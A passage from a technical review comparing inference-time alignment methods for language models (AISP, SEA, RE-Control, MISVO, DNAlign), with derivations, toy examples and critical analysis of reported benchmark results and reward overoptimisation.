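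Unlike the driving controller, AISP does not fix the first token and then replan, because fixing early tokens would make the answers less varied. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) also plans without training anything, but it works on text. The frozen model generates candidate passages, and the method evaluates rewards at intermediate subgoals and stores the good subgoals to narrow the search.

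Kanai and colleagues prove that AISP becomes best-of-N when there is one round and $\lambda$ approaches zero. In that limit, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring answer, and decoding with that answer's noise reproduces it. In practice, a single round is equivalent to best-of-N at any $\lambda$, because the program returns the best answer so far and never uses the updated vectors. Any advantage over best-of-N must come from later rounds.

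### A thousand answers per prompt

The experiments used 1,000 test prompts each from SHP and HH-RLHF, with answers of up to 128 tokens. AISP ran 32 rounds of 32 samples, and best-of-N chose from the same total number of samples, 1,024. Either UltraRM-13B or Eurus-7B guided the search, but UltraRM gave the final scores in every case. The table shows averages over three trials.

| Dataset | Base model | Guide | Best-of-1,024 | AISP | RE-Control |
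|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Llama3-8B | UltraRM | −2.38 | −1.39 | −9.28 |
| SHP | Vicuna-7B | UltraRM | −1.78 | −1.46 | −5.67 |
| SHP | Gemma3-4B | UltraRM | −3.43 | −2.39 | −9.97 |
| SHP | Llama3-8B | Eurus | −6.42 | −6.17 | −9.62 |
| SHP | Vicuna-7B | Eurus | −3.83 | −3.72 | −5.24 |
| SHP | Gemma3-4B | Eurus | −6.45 | −5.78 | −10.1 |
| HH-RLHF | Llama3-8B | UltraRM | −2.62 | −2.45 | −7.54 |
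| HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B | UltraRM | −3.08 | −2.86 | −4.43 |
| HH-RLHF | Gemma3-4B | UltraRM | −2.60 | −2.18 | −9.00 |
| HH-RLHF | Llama3-8B | Eurus | −5.02 | −4.96 | −11.28 |
| HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B | Eurus | −3.71 | −3.65 | −10.24 |
| HH-RLHF | Gemma3-4B | Eurus | −4.82 | −4.80 | −10.81 |

AISP beat best-of-N in all twelve settings. The reward scale has an arbitrary zero point, so the gain of up to about 40% that Kanai and colleagues report means little as a percentage. The average gain was 0.53 points when UltraRM both guided the search and gave the final score, and 0.20 when Eurus guided it. The difference could mean that Eurus is a weaker guide, or that the search exploits quirks of the reward model guiding it.

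AISP's advantage was smaller when GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts per setting, again over three trials. On average, AISP won 42.6% of the comparisons and best-of-N won 37.6%, and the rest were draws. AISP's lead was roughly two to three standard errors. For Llama3-8B on SHP with UltraRM, the reward gap of 0.99 corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring AISP's answer under the Bradley–Terry rule, but AISP won only 55% of the comparisons that had a winner. AISP's coherence was within 0.03 of best-of-N's, and its diversity differed by −0.06 to +0.09.

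AISP's advantage over best-of-N depends on generating many answers per prompt. Its best answer scored below best-of-N's in the early rounds and above it later. With 512 answers per prompt, AISP had the higher average reward in seven of the twelve settings, tied in two and lost in three.

Kanai and colleagues also tested Llama3-8B on other tasks. AISP solved 41.4% of the HumanEval programming problems and best-of-N solved 34.1%, a difference of about twelve problems. On school mathematics (GSM8K), AISP scored 67.5% and best-of-N 66.0%.

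Entesari and colleagues, whose own method also samples whole answers, tested AISP independently with 256 or 1,024 answers per prompt, depending on the model. On 500 SHP prompts AISP beat best-of-N with all four models, by 0.17 to 1.29 points of a different reward model. On 120 programming problems the reward was the share of unit tests passed, and AISP did no better than best-of-N:

| Base model | Best-of-N | AISP, $\lambda = 0.1$ | AISP, $\lambda = 1$ |
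|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 70.3 | 67.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 73.9 | 74.2 | 73.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 73.3 | 70.8 | 70.0 |

Unit tests may work poorly as a reward for AISP because many programs get the same score. If every answer in a round has the same reward, the weights are nearly equal and AISP learns nothing from that round. The HumanEval experiment used UltraRM, whose scores vary continuously. Entesari and colleagues also used one noise level and one value of $\rho$ throughout, so better settings might have helped AISP.

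### The comparison with RE-Control

AISP's lead over RE-Control is much larger than its lead over best-of-N, but the methods did not use equal computation. AISP and best-of-N each generated and scored 1,024 answers per prompt. Kanai and colleagues do not report a comparable budget for RE-Control, which normally generates one answer. Best-of-N, which uses no control input, also beat RE-Control in every setting, by at least 1.35 points. Most of the gap therefore comes from choosing among many finished answers, and a fairer test would have let RE-Control choose among several steered answers.

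RE-Control also seems to have run with poor settings, since it hardly steered Llama3-8B or Vicuna on SHP. With RE-Control, Llama3-8B's answers had a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.172, less than the toy edit in an earlier section produced at a single token. Vicuna's reward of −5.67 was about what Kong and colleagues measured without any steering.

In others it destroyed the text. With Gemma3-4B and Eurus on HH-RLHF, diversity fell to 0.00003 and coherence to 0.025, so the answers were almost pure repetition. Llama3-8B and Vicuna also broke down on HH-RLHF with Eurus. The best values of $\lambda$ for AISP were 60 to 480 with Eurus and 0.3 to 0.7 with UltraRM, so Eurus's rewards must be hundreds of times larger. A step size that suits UltraRM would therefore change the hidden states far too much with Eurus. This doesn't explain why the SHP answers stayed intact. Kanai and colleagues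 report that they tuned only the "learning rate of value function" and otherwise kept the settings of the published code, apparently including the number of updates.

These results show that 1,024 attempts beat one steered attempt, but they don't show that a value function is unnecessary. Entesari and colleagues later left RE-Control out of their experiments, citing its weaker results in this comparison and a lack of computing power.

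Updating the vectors takes almost none of AISP's running time. One round of 32 answers with Llama3-8B took 7.75 seconds on an A100 GPU, about 1% longer than best-of-32. But the rounds have to run one after another, so 32 rounds would take about four minutes per prompt.

Processing several prompts together saves time. With four prompts and eight samples per round, AISP took 9.35 seconds per prompt and best-of-32 took 6.83. Grouping prompts of similar length cut AISP's time to 7.38 seconds. This batched version reached higher rewards than best-of-128 with the same number of answers, as long as each round had at least four samples per prompt.

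### Following the reward model's own gradient

AISP learns from the reward model's scores but not from its gradient. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, released in May 2025, uses the gradient. Its method, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), edits the answer itself instead of a hidden state. It samples a draft from the base model and stores, for each position, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The whole table of scores, $y$, then changes step by step:

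$$y \leftarrow y + \eta\, \nabla_y \Big(\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\, r(x, y)\Big) + \epsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. The expression in brackets is the logarithm of the ideal distribution $\pi^*$, apart from the constant $\log Z(x)$, which drops out of the gradient.

This procedure is Langevin sampling. Without noise, it would climb to the nearest peak of the target distribution. If the steps were small and the noise were the right size, the share of time it spent in each region would eventually match that region's probability.

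SEA only approximates this. Text consists of discrete tokens, so SEA gives both models the top-scoring token at each position but computes the gradient as if it had given them the softmax probabilities. It also stops after a limited number of steps, 10 to 50 in the timing tests. The base model then rewrites the result to remove repetition and complete unfinished sentences.

The main experiments start from four drafts per prompt. The next table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 520 dangerous AdvBench requests and of truthful answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions.

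| Base model | Harmful: unsteered | Best-of-64 | SEA | Truthful: unsteered | Best-of-64 | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.96 | 43.85 | 5.58 | 59 | 78 | 78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.77 | 28.27 | 6.92 | 64 | 74 | 80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.42 | 8.85 | 3.85 | 62 | 72 | 76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 72 | 77 | 89 |

SEA helps most when the base model rarely writes a safe answer, since best-of-N can only choose from what the model writes. It can also change the beginning of an answer in response to a problem near the end, which a token-by-token method cannot do.

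The reward gradient may not account for all of the reduction in harmful responses. Without the reward term, the method still cut the 1-billion-parameter model's harmful rate to 19.62%, well below the rate for best-of-64. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* attributes this to random exploration. The final rewriting step could also remove harmful content, and the paper describes no such step for the baselines.

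The best-of-N baseline looks weak on mathematics. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, the best of eight answers had an average reward of 4.84, while a single answer had 6.19. Choosing the best of eight cannot lower the expected reward if all the answers come from the same sampler, so the eight candidates probably came from worse sampling settings than the single answer. Best-of-64 solved 16% of these problems, the unsteered model solved 27.5%, and SEA solved 32%.

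In a small comparison on Llama-3-8B, RE-Control gave harmful answers to 7.70% of the AdvBench requests and truthful answers to 74% of the TruthfulQA questions. It did slightly better than best-of-64 on both, which contrasts sharply with the results of Kanai and colleagues. SEA did better than RE-Control on AdvBench, but its two-point lead on TruthfulQA is a difference of only two questions.

SEA took 4.7 to 9.2 seconds per answer on Llama-3-8B, depending on the number of drafts and steps, and best-of-64 took 7.3 seconds. SEA used more memory, 34 to 48 gigabytes on each of two processors compared with 28 for best-of-64, because it computes gradients through both large models.

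SEA needs a reward model that supplies a gradient with respect to each input token, which rules out unit tests and commercial services that return only a score. The base model and the reward model must also use the same tokens, a requirement that *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states for a closely related method. That method uses gradients to improve a draft, samples a new first token from the result, and keeps it only if a fresh continuation earns a higher reward. It then moves to the next token. Between 29% and 40% of its proposals failed to raise the reward, compared with about 66% for random resampling, so the gradient carries useful information despite the approximation.

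### Paying once or paying per prompt

By a rough count, sampling quickly uses up what it saves in training. RE-Control's SHP training data contains one scored answer for each of 349,000 prompts. AISP generates and scores 1,024 answers per prompt, so it reaches that total after 341 prompts, or about 400 if the count includes training the value network. With 32 answers per prompt, sampling takes nearly 11,000 prompts to generate 349,000 answers.

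A value function therefore suits a service that answers many prompts with the same model and the same reward. RE-Control also generates a single answer from beginning to end, so the user can read it as it appears. It doesn't need the reward model during generation, which saves about 26 gigabytes of memory if that model is UltraRM.

Sampling works well when there are few prompts and quality matters more than speed, or when the reward changes often, for example from user to user. AISP can switch to another reward model or base model immediately, while RE-Control needs a new value function for each. Sampling also scores the finished answer it returns, whereas an error in a value function's prediction can go unnoticed.

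SEA also avoids training, but developers need access to the reward model's weights and enough memory for the gradients. Wang and colleagues call this kind of search "deamortized" PPO, because it repeats the optimisation for every answer, whereas PPO does it once and stores the result in the weights. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* suggests reducing the delay by training a model to approximate SEA's search, but that model would need training, as RE-Control's value function does.

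## Overoptimisation and ways to limit the edit

RE-Control's edits help only up to a certain size. Kong and colleagues varied the step size and the number of updates with Vicuna-7B on 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts. As the step size grew, the average reward rose and then fell. As the number of updates grew, the reward rose, fell and rose again, while diversity and coherence dropped almost to zero. Diversity that low means near-total repetition; for example, one word written 128 times scores about 0.0000005. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, eventually fell too.

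Kong and colleagues describe the irregular path as escaping one local minimum and then moving toward another. They take the collapse in diversity and coherence as evidence of reward overoptimisation. Any of several errors could produce this pattern.

### Where the errors come from

The gradient search raises only the value network's prediction, made while the model is still writing, of the score the reward model will give the answer. The value network is wrong if the reward falls while the prediction rises, and the reward model is wrong if the answer's real quality falls while the reward rises. Reward-model errors alone cannot explain the drop in reward at large step sizes, because an accurate prediction of a flawed score would still lead to higher scores. The later rise in reward looks more like a reward-model error, since it seems to have occurred in text that had already lost its diversity.

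A flawed reward model can ruin the answers even if everything else works perfectly. Suppose the base model gives ordinary answers 99% of the time, with a quality of 3, and good ones 1% of the time, with a quality of 5. The reward model scores both correctly. One answer in a million is gibberish with a quality of 0, and the reward model gives it 7 by mistake. The ideal distribution $\pi^*$ then has these averages:

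| $\lambda$ | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Answer quality improves under moderate optimisation, then declines as stronger optimisation finds gibberish. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which this decline is inevitable and proposes tuning the strength of optimisation to stop near the peak. Best-of-N has the same weakness. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers a variant that provably removes it, but notes that this variant may be too conservative in practice. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), most methods that search for a better answer during generation assume that the reward is exact.

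RE-Control adds the errors of its value network to those of the reward model. Editing the pre-logit state only changes the next token's probabilities, so the true expected reward can never exceed the value of the best available token. The network's prediction has no such limit, because far enough along any straight line the network stays on one linear piece, and if that piece slopes upward, the predicted value grows indefinitely.

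Long edits also explain the repetition, although nobody has tested this directly. When $u_t$ is long enough, the score changes $W u_t$ outweigh the base model's own scores, and the token with the largest change becomes the most likely in any context. In the toy model, five times the edit (−0.5, 1) gives B a probability of 99.8%. If the value network's slope is similar at the next state, the same token is again the most likely. Kanai and colleagues measured near-zero diversity when they ran RE-Control with the Eurus reward model, which is consistent with this explanation.

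The value function is unreliable far from the states in its training data. Editing a middle layer adds another problem because the later layers must process the unfamiliar state. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this by assuming that natural activations lie near a curved surface, and that the later layers decode a state less reliably the further it is from that surface. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that stronger steering brings diminishing gains, while repetition and perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is) worsen sharply past a certain strength.

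One remedy is to move the edited state back toward states the model produces without editing. *A Coin Flip Per Token* rescales each edited activation to its original length and adds a penalty for repeated tokens. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a generative model on activations and uses it to correct edited ones, which improved the trade-off between concept strength and fluency in Llama-8B. In RE-Control, only the head and the value network take the edited vector as input, so a correction would mainly protect the value network's predictions and would not directly limit the change in token probabilities.

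### From the length of an edit to its effect

Entesari and colleagues penalise an edit by how much it changes the token probabilities rather than by its length. They derive this penalty from the KL divergence.

Let $\delta = W u_t$ be the changes in the token scores, and let $p_\tau$ be the token distribution after adding a fraction $\tau$ of them. If $Z_\tau$ is the sum in the denominator of the softmax, then

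$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\tau \,\|\, p_0) = \tau\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\tau}[\delta] - \log\frac{Z_\tau}{Z_0}$$

As $\tau$ increases, $\log Z_\tau$ grows at the rate $\mathbb{E}_{p_\tau}[\delta]$, and this expectation itself grows at the rate $\mathrm{Var}_{p_\tau}(\delta)$. Differentiating the whole expression therefore leaves $\tau\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_\tau}(\delta)$, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_0) = \int_0^1 \tau\, \mathrm{Var}_{p_\tau}(\delta)\, d\tau \;\approx\; \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(\delta)$$

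The approximation treats the variance as constant, which is reasonable for small edits. In matrix form it is

$$\tfrac12\, u_t^\top F_t\, u_t, \qquad F_t = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_0) - p_0 p_0^\top\big) W$$

where $F_t$ is called the Fisher information matrix. It is the covariance of the head's rows when one draws tokens from the base distribution.

In the toy model, the edit (−0.5, 1) changes the scores by −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Under the base probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the variance of these changes is 0.416, so the penalty is 0.208. The exact KL divergence is 0.272. The penalty is too low because the variance rises to 0.543 as the edit makes B more likely. For an edit one tenth as long, the penalty is only about 5% too low.

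An edit that raises every score equally has no variance and incurs no penalty. The same is true of a move along the third coordinate in the extended toy model, because the head does not use that coordinate.

For longer edits, the penalty can even rank two directions in the wrong order. An edit along (1, 0) with the same length as (−0.5, 1) has the higher penalty, 0.265, but its exact KL divergence is 0.134, about half that of the other edit. This is because token A is already likely, and the variance shrinks as A approaches certainty. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can be higher or lower than the true divergence.

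Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, reach a related conclusion about steering with a linear probe. A probe's weight vector describes how a concept's score changes with the state, and adding that vector directly to the state treats all directions as if they changed the token probabilities equally. They instead move the average of the head's rows, weighted by the token probabilities, in the direction of the probe, then find the state that produces this average. They prove that any edit that reaches a given probe score with the smallest KL divergence has this form. For small edits, this amounts to multiplying the probe's vector by the inverse of $F_t$.

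In one of Park and colleagues' examples, Gemma-3-4B is given a sentence ending in "to build and", and steering is meant to change the next verb to its third-person form. Ordinary steering shifted much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Their method moved probability directly from words such as "maintain" to "maintains".

### What the theorems guarantee

The derivation covers a single token after a known text. In a whole answer, an edit at one position also affects the text that later tokens follow. Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient of the answer's KL divergence is the sum of the direct effect on the current token, which the Fisher matrix describes, and a term from the later tokens. Sample estimates of this second term are noisy.

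Their method leaves out the second part. It also uses an average matrix $\bar F_t$ for each position, computed from texts generated by the unsteered model. They prove that for a fixed answer length, the total error in the gradient shrinks with the square of the edits' size. Halving the size of every edit roughly halves the gradient but reduces the limit on its error to a quarter.

This guarantee covers very small edits. The limit includes a factor of $\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ here is the vocabulary size, so the factor is about 180 for 32,000 tokens. Entesari and colleagues note that the result does not ensure accuracy for large edits or rule out errors building up over repeated updates.

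### MISVO

Entesari and colleagues call their method Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization, or MISVO. Like AISP, it needs no value function and optimises one vector per position on each prompt. It starts with all vectors at zero and repeats the following steps $N$ times:

1. Write $K$ answers with the current vectors and score them.
2. Compare each answer's reward $R_i$ with the average reward of the others, $\bar R_i$.
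3. Update every vector with

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \eta\left(\frac1K \sum_i (R_i - \bar R_i)\, W^\top\big(e_{y_t^i} - p_t^i\big) \;-\; \lambda\, \bar F_t\, u_t\right)$$

Here $e_{y_t^i}$ is a vector with a 1 for the token that answer $i$ has at position $t$ and 0 elsewhere, and $p_t^i$ holds the probabilities from which the model sampled that token. The first term moves the state toward the tokens of better-than-average answers. In the toy model, if the model samples B and that answer scores one point more than the others, the sample contributes (0, 1) − (0.575, 0.155), or (−0.575, 0.845). The second term pulls the vectors back in proportion to their effect on the probabilities. MISVO estimates $\bar F_t$ from the first $K$ answers, which come from the base model because the vectors are still zero. It returns the highest-scoring of all $NK$ answers.

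The previous section's experiments comparing AISP with best-of-N also included MISVO. All three methods generated the same number of answers, each up to 512 tokens long. A reward model with 0.6 billion parameters scored the answers on SHP, and unit tests scored those on MBPP+, a dataset of programming problems. The table shows averages over three runs. For AISP on MBPP+, it shows the better of the two settings.

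| Task | Base model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | LFM2.5-1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| SHP | Gemma3-4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| SHP | Llama3-8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| SHP | Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| MBPP+ | LFM2.5-1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| MBPP+ | Gemma3-4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| MBPP+ | Llama3-8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

MISVO had the highest average in six of the seven settings, counting a tie with best-of-N on Llama3-8B's programming problems. On SHP its diversity was slightly higher than best-of-N's, and its coherence was at most 0.017 lower. We can't conclude from the SHP gains that people would prefer the answers, because the same reward model guided the search and scored the final answers. Unit tests are harder to exploit, so the programming results are better evidence, but the gains there were at most 3.6 points.

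In a separate test on 100 SHP prompts with the smallest model, Entesari and colleagues replaced the Fisher penalty with other penalties and measured the KL divergence of the final vectors on texts from the base model. The length of a vector poorly predicted how much the text changed.

| Method | Reward | Length of all edits together | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
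| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 304 |
| Sampled KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120 |
| Squared-length penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | | |

AISP's edits were 5.5 times as long as the unpenalised version's, but their KL divergence was less than twice as large. The Fisher penalty reduced the squared length by 49% and the divergence by 71%, so it mainly shortened the edits in the directions that affect the text most.

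The comparison is less informative about which penalty is best. The squared-length penalty kept the edits so close to zero that the method hardly steered, and a smaller coefficient might have worked much better. The sampled KL penalty targets the same quantity that the Fisher penalty approximates, so its poor result probably reflects noise or tuning, though Entesari and colleagues do not identify the cause. They also tried two versions of the Fisher matrix that follow the steered model more closely. In a single run, these more accurate approximations brought no visible benefit, with rewards of 9.06 and 8.92, compared with 9.26 for the simpler matrix from the base model.

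An edit described as "minimally invasive" can still be large. A KL divergence of 47.5 is about ten times the upper limit of 4.5 for best-of-256. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the first is a sum over texts that the base model wrote, but edits this large are probably outside the range that the theorems describe.

MISVO is also slower than best-of-N and needs more memory. On an H200 processor, MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt with LFM2.5-1.2B and 167 with Gemma3-4B, while best-of-N took 24 and 79, and AISP took 43 and 196. MISVO's peak memory with Gemma was 38.8 gigabytes, more than three times that of best-of-N, partly because it stores hidden states from the first answers. Entesari and colleagues did not compare the two methods given equal time, in which best-of-N could have sampled about twice as many answers.

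### A Fisher penalty for a learned value function

Entesari and colleagues did not combine their penalty with a learned value function. The equations suggest that combining them would work, with one serious complication, but no experiment has confirmed the reasoning below.

The penalty suits RE-Control better than MISVO in some ways, because RE-Control edits one token at a time after a known text and so can use the exact matrix for that text instead of an average. It could also penalise the exact KL divergence of the next token, whose gradient is $F_t(u_t)\,u_t$, where $F_t(u_t)$ is the matrix evaluated at the edited probabilities.

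For a small edit, let $g$ be the gradient of the value function. Maximising $g \cdot u - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} u^\top F_t u$ then gives

$$u_t = \tfrac1\lambda\, F_t^{\dagger}\, g$$

where $F_t^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix except along directions that have no effect. In the toy model with a reward of 1 for B, the exact gradient is (−0.141, 0.207), and multiplying it by $F_t^\dagger$ gives (−1/3, 2/3). The resulting score changes are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, so B gains on both other tokens equally. After division by $\lambda$, this is exactly the edit that produces $\pi^*$. The plain gradient lowers A more than C, although both earn the same reward.

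*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to steer middle layers with linear probes. It accounts for the later layers by tracing how a small change at the edited layer affects the output. The tests changed verb endings, such as "run" to "runs". At the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the usual steering methods disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens a median of 1.8 to 3.6 times as much as FishBack did for the same change in the verb. Unlike a general reward for helpfulness, these tests had clearly defined target words.

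The formula assumes an accurate gradient, but RE-Control's gradient can include false slopes, such as the slope of 2 along the third coordinate in the extended toy model. If the head ignores that coordinate completely, the pseudoinverse removes the false slope. But if the head responds to it very weakly, with an entry of 0.001 in the Fisher matrix, the formula moves the state by 2,000 along it at $\lambda = 1$, because this appears to raise the reward with little KL divergence per unit moved. By the quadratic estimate, this movement adds 2,000 to the KL divergence, while the useful part of the edit adds 0.09.

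Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix limits this movement. With a constant of 0.1, the false coordinate contributes a divergence of about 0.2, which is still more than the useful part contributes. Wang and colleagues add such a term because their matrix is hard to invert. For a learned value function, it would combine the Fisher penalty with the squared-length penalty, which also keeps the state closer to the states the network was trained on.

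A simpler safeguard is to compute the exact divergence and shorten the edit if it is too large. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) tries several steering strengths and uses the largest one that keeps the next token's KL divergence below a threshold. RE-Control could do this after its gradient search. The limit would hold for each token even if the value function were wrong, but an edit in a misleading direction could still make most of the change the limit allows.

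Both safeguards take extra computation. Multiplying a vector by the Fisher matrix requires two passes through the head, about 0.5 billion operations for Vicuna-7B. Doing this at each of 30 gradient steps adds about 16 billion operations per token, more than the base model needs. Checking a few edit lengths at the end would take far less computation.

### DNAlign

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps RE-Control's value function but restricts the direction of its edits. To make answers safer without damaging the model's general knowledge, it finds the directions that ordinary, harmless prompts use most and removes them from the control input.

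They run neutral prompts from SHP through the model and collect the final-layer states as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. A singular value decomposition finds the $k$ perpendicular directions that account for most of these states. With those directions as the columns of $U$, the projection is

$$P = I - U U^\top$$

The gradient search then evaluates the value function at $o_t + P u_t$, and the model uses the projected input $P u_t$. If the only protected direction is (1, 0), the projection turns the toy edit (−0.5, 1) into (0, 1). Dang and colleagues use 20,000 prompts and choose $k$ by cross-validation, but do not give its value. The choice matters because $P$ removes more of the edit as $k$ grows, and removes all of it when $k$ equals the dimension of the state.

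The projection does not guarantee what Dang and colleagues intend. They take the idea from methods that edit a model's weights. If a weight change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta k_0 = 0$ for a neutral state $k_0$, then $(W + \Delta)k_0 = W k_0$, and the output for that state stays exactly the same. DNAlign adds a vector to the state instead, so the new scores are

$$W(k_0 + P u) = W k_0 + W P u$$

The last term is generally not zero, even though $P u$ is perpendicular to $k_0$. In the toy model, the edit (0, 1) is perpendicular to the state (1, 0) but still raises B's probability from 24% to 49%. The projection also removes the same directions for harmless and harmful prompts. To protect the token probabilities, a projection would have to remove the directions to which the head is sensitive, rather than those in which neutral states lie.

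The experiments nevertheless favour DNAlign over RE-Control. UltraRM-13B computes the rewards, and the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rates quality from 1 to 10.

| Base model | Dataset | Reward: base | RE-Control | DNAlign | Quality: base | RE-Control | DNAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | HH-RLHF | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 5.36 | 5.94 | 6.16 |
| Vicuna-7B | SHP | 0.39 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 6.33 | 6.50 | 6.97 |
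| Qwen-7B | HH-RLHF | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 7.15 | 7.25 | 7.38 |
| Qwen-7B | SHP | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 6.66 | 6.69 | 6.90 |

DNAlign's reward was 0.22 to 0.35 points higher than RE-Control's in every setting. This is surprising, because restricting the edit should make a high reward harder to reach if the value function is accurate. One possible explanation is that the main directions of neutral prompts describe the topic or tone of the conversation, so removing them would remove some of the false slopes that a value function learns from the context. Different settings for the two methods could also explain the gap. Dang and colleagues don't report results for DNAlign with only the projection removed.

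On unfamiliar harmful prompts, the reward for Qwen-7B rose from 0.34 to 0.80 on RealToxicityPrompts and reached 0.55 on ToxiGen. Dang and colleagues describe these as increases of 137% and 229%, but under the Bradley–Terry rule, a person would prefer the steered answer only about 61% and 59% of the time. They do not report the share of harmful answers, so the results do not directly show how much safer the model became. The quality score was slightly below the base model's on some of these datasets.

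To test whether the model kept its abilities, Dang and colleagues used six collections of harmless prompts, including Dolly, Alpaca and Reddit ELI5. Diversity and coherence stayed close to the base model's, and the quality score was usually higher than RE-Control's, though sometimes slightly lower than the base model's. None of these measures tests factual accuracy. Coherence here means how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, which is only weak evidence that its claims are true. Testing retained knowledge would require asking questions with known answers, with and without steering.

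UltraRM-13B supplied the rewards for both training the value function and the final evaluation, and SHP supplied both the neutral prompts for the projection and the harmless requests used to test its effect. The results have no error bars. The reward scale is also puzzling. Kong and colleagues measured an average of −5.68 for unsteered Vicuna-7B on SHP with the same reward model, while Dang and colleagues report 0.39. Dang and colleagues allow longer answers, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a six-point gap, so the two papers may format the reward model's input differently.

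Dang and colleagues also varied the step size from 0.1 to 1.0 and the number of iterations from 10 to 100, using Qwen-7B. Reward levelled off or fell once the step size exceeded 0.5, but diversity mostly stayed between 0.933 and 0.942. This decline was much milder than the collapse that Kong and colleagues saw with Vicuna-7B. Without the same sweep for RE-Control on Qwen-7B, it is unclear whether the projection prevented a collapse or the edits were too small to cause one.

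Without batching, 1,000 prompts took 51 minutes with the base model, 72 with RE-Control and 124 with DNAlign. Dang and colleagues attribute the extra time to the projection, but they also report that the projection accounts for less than 0.1% of the total. More gradient steps could explain the difference. In batches of ten, DNAlign took 12.4 minutes and the other two took about 10.6.
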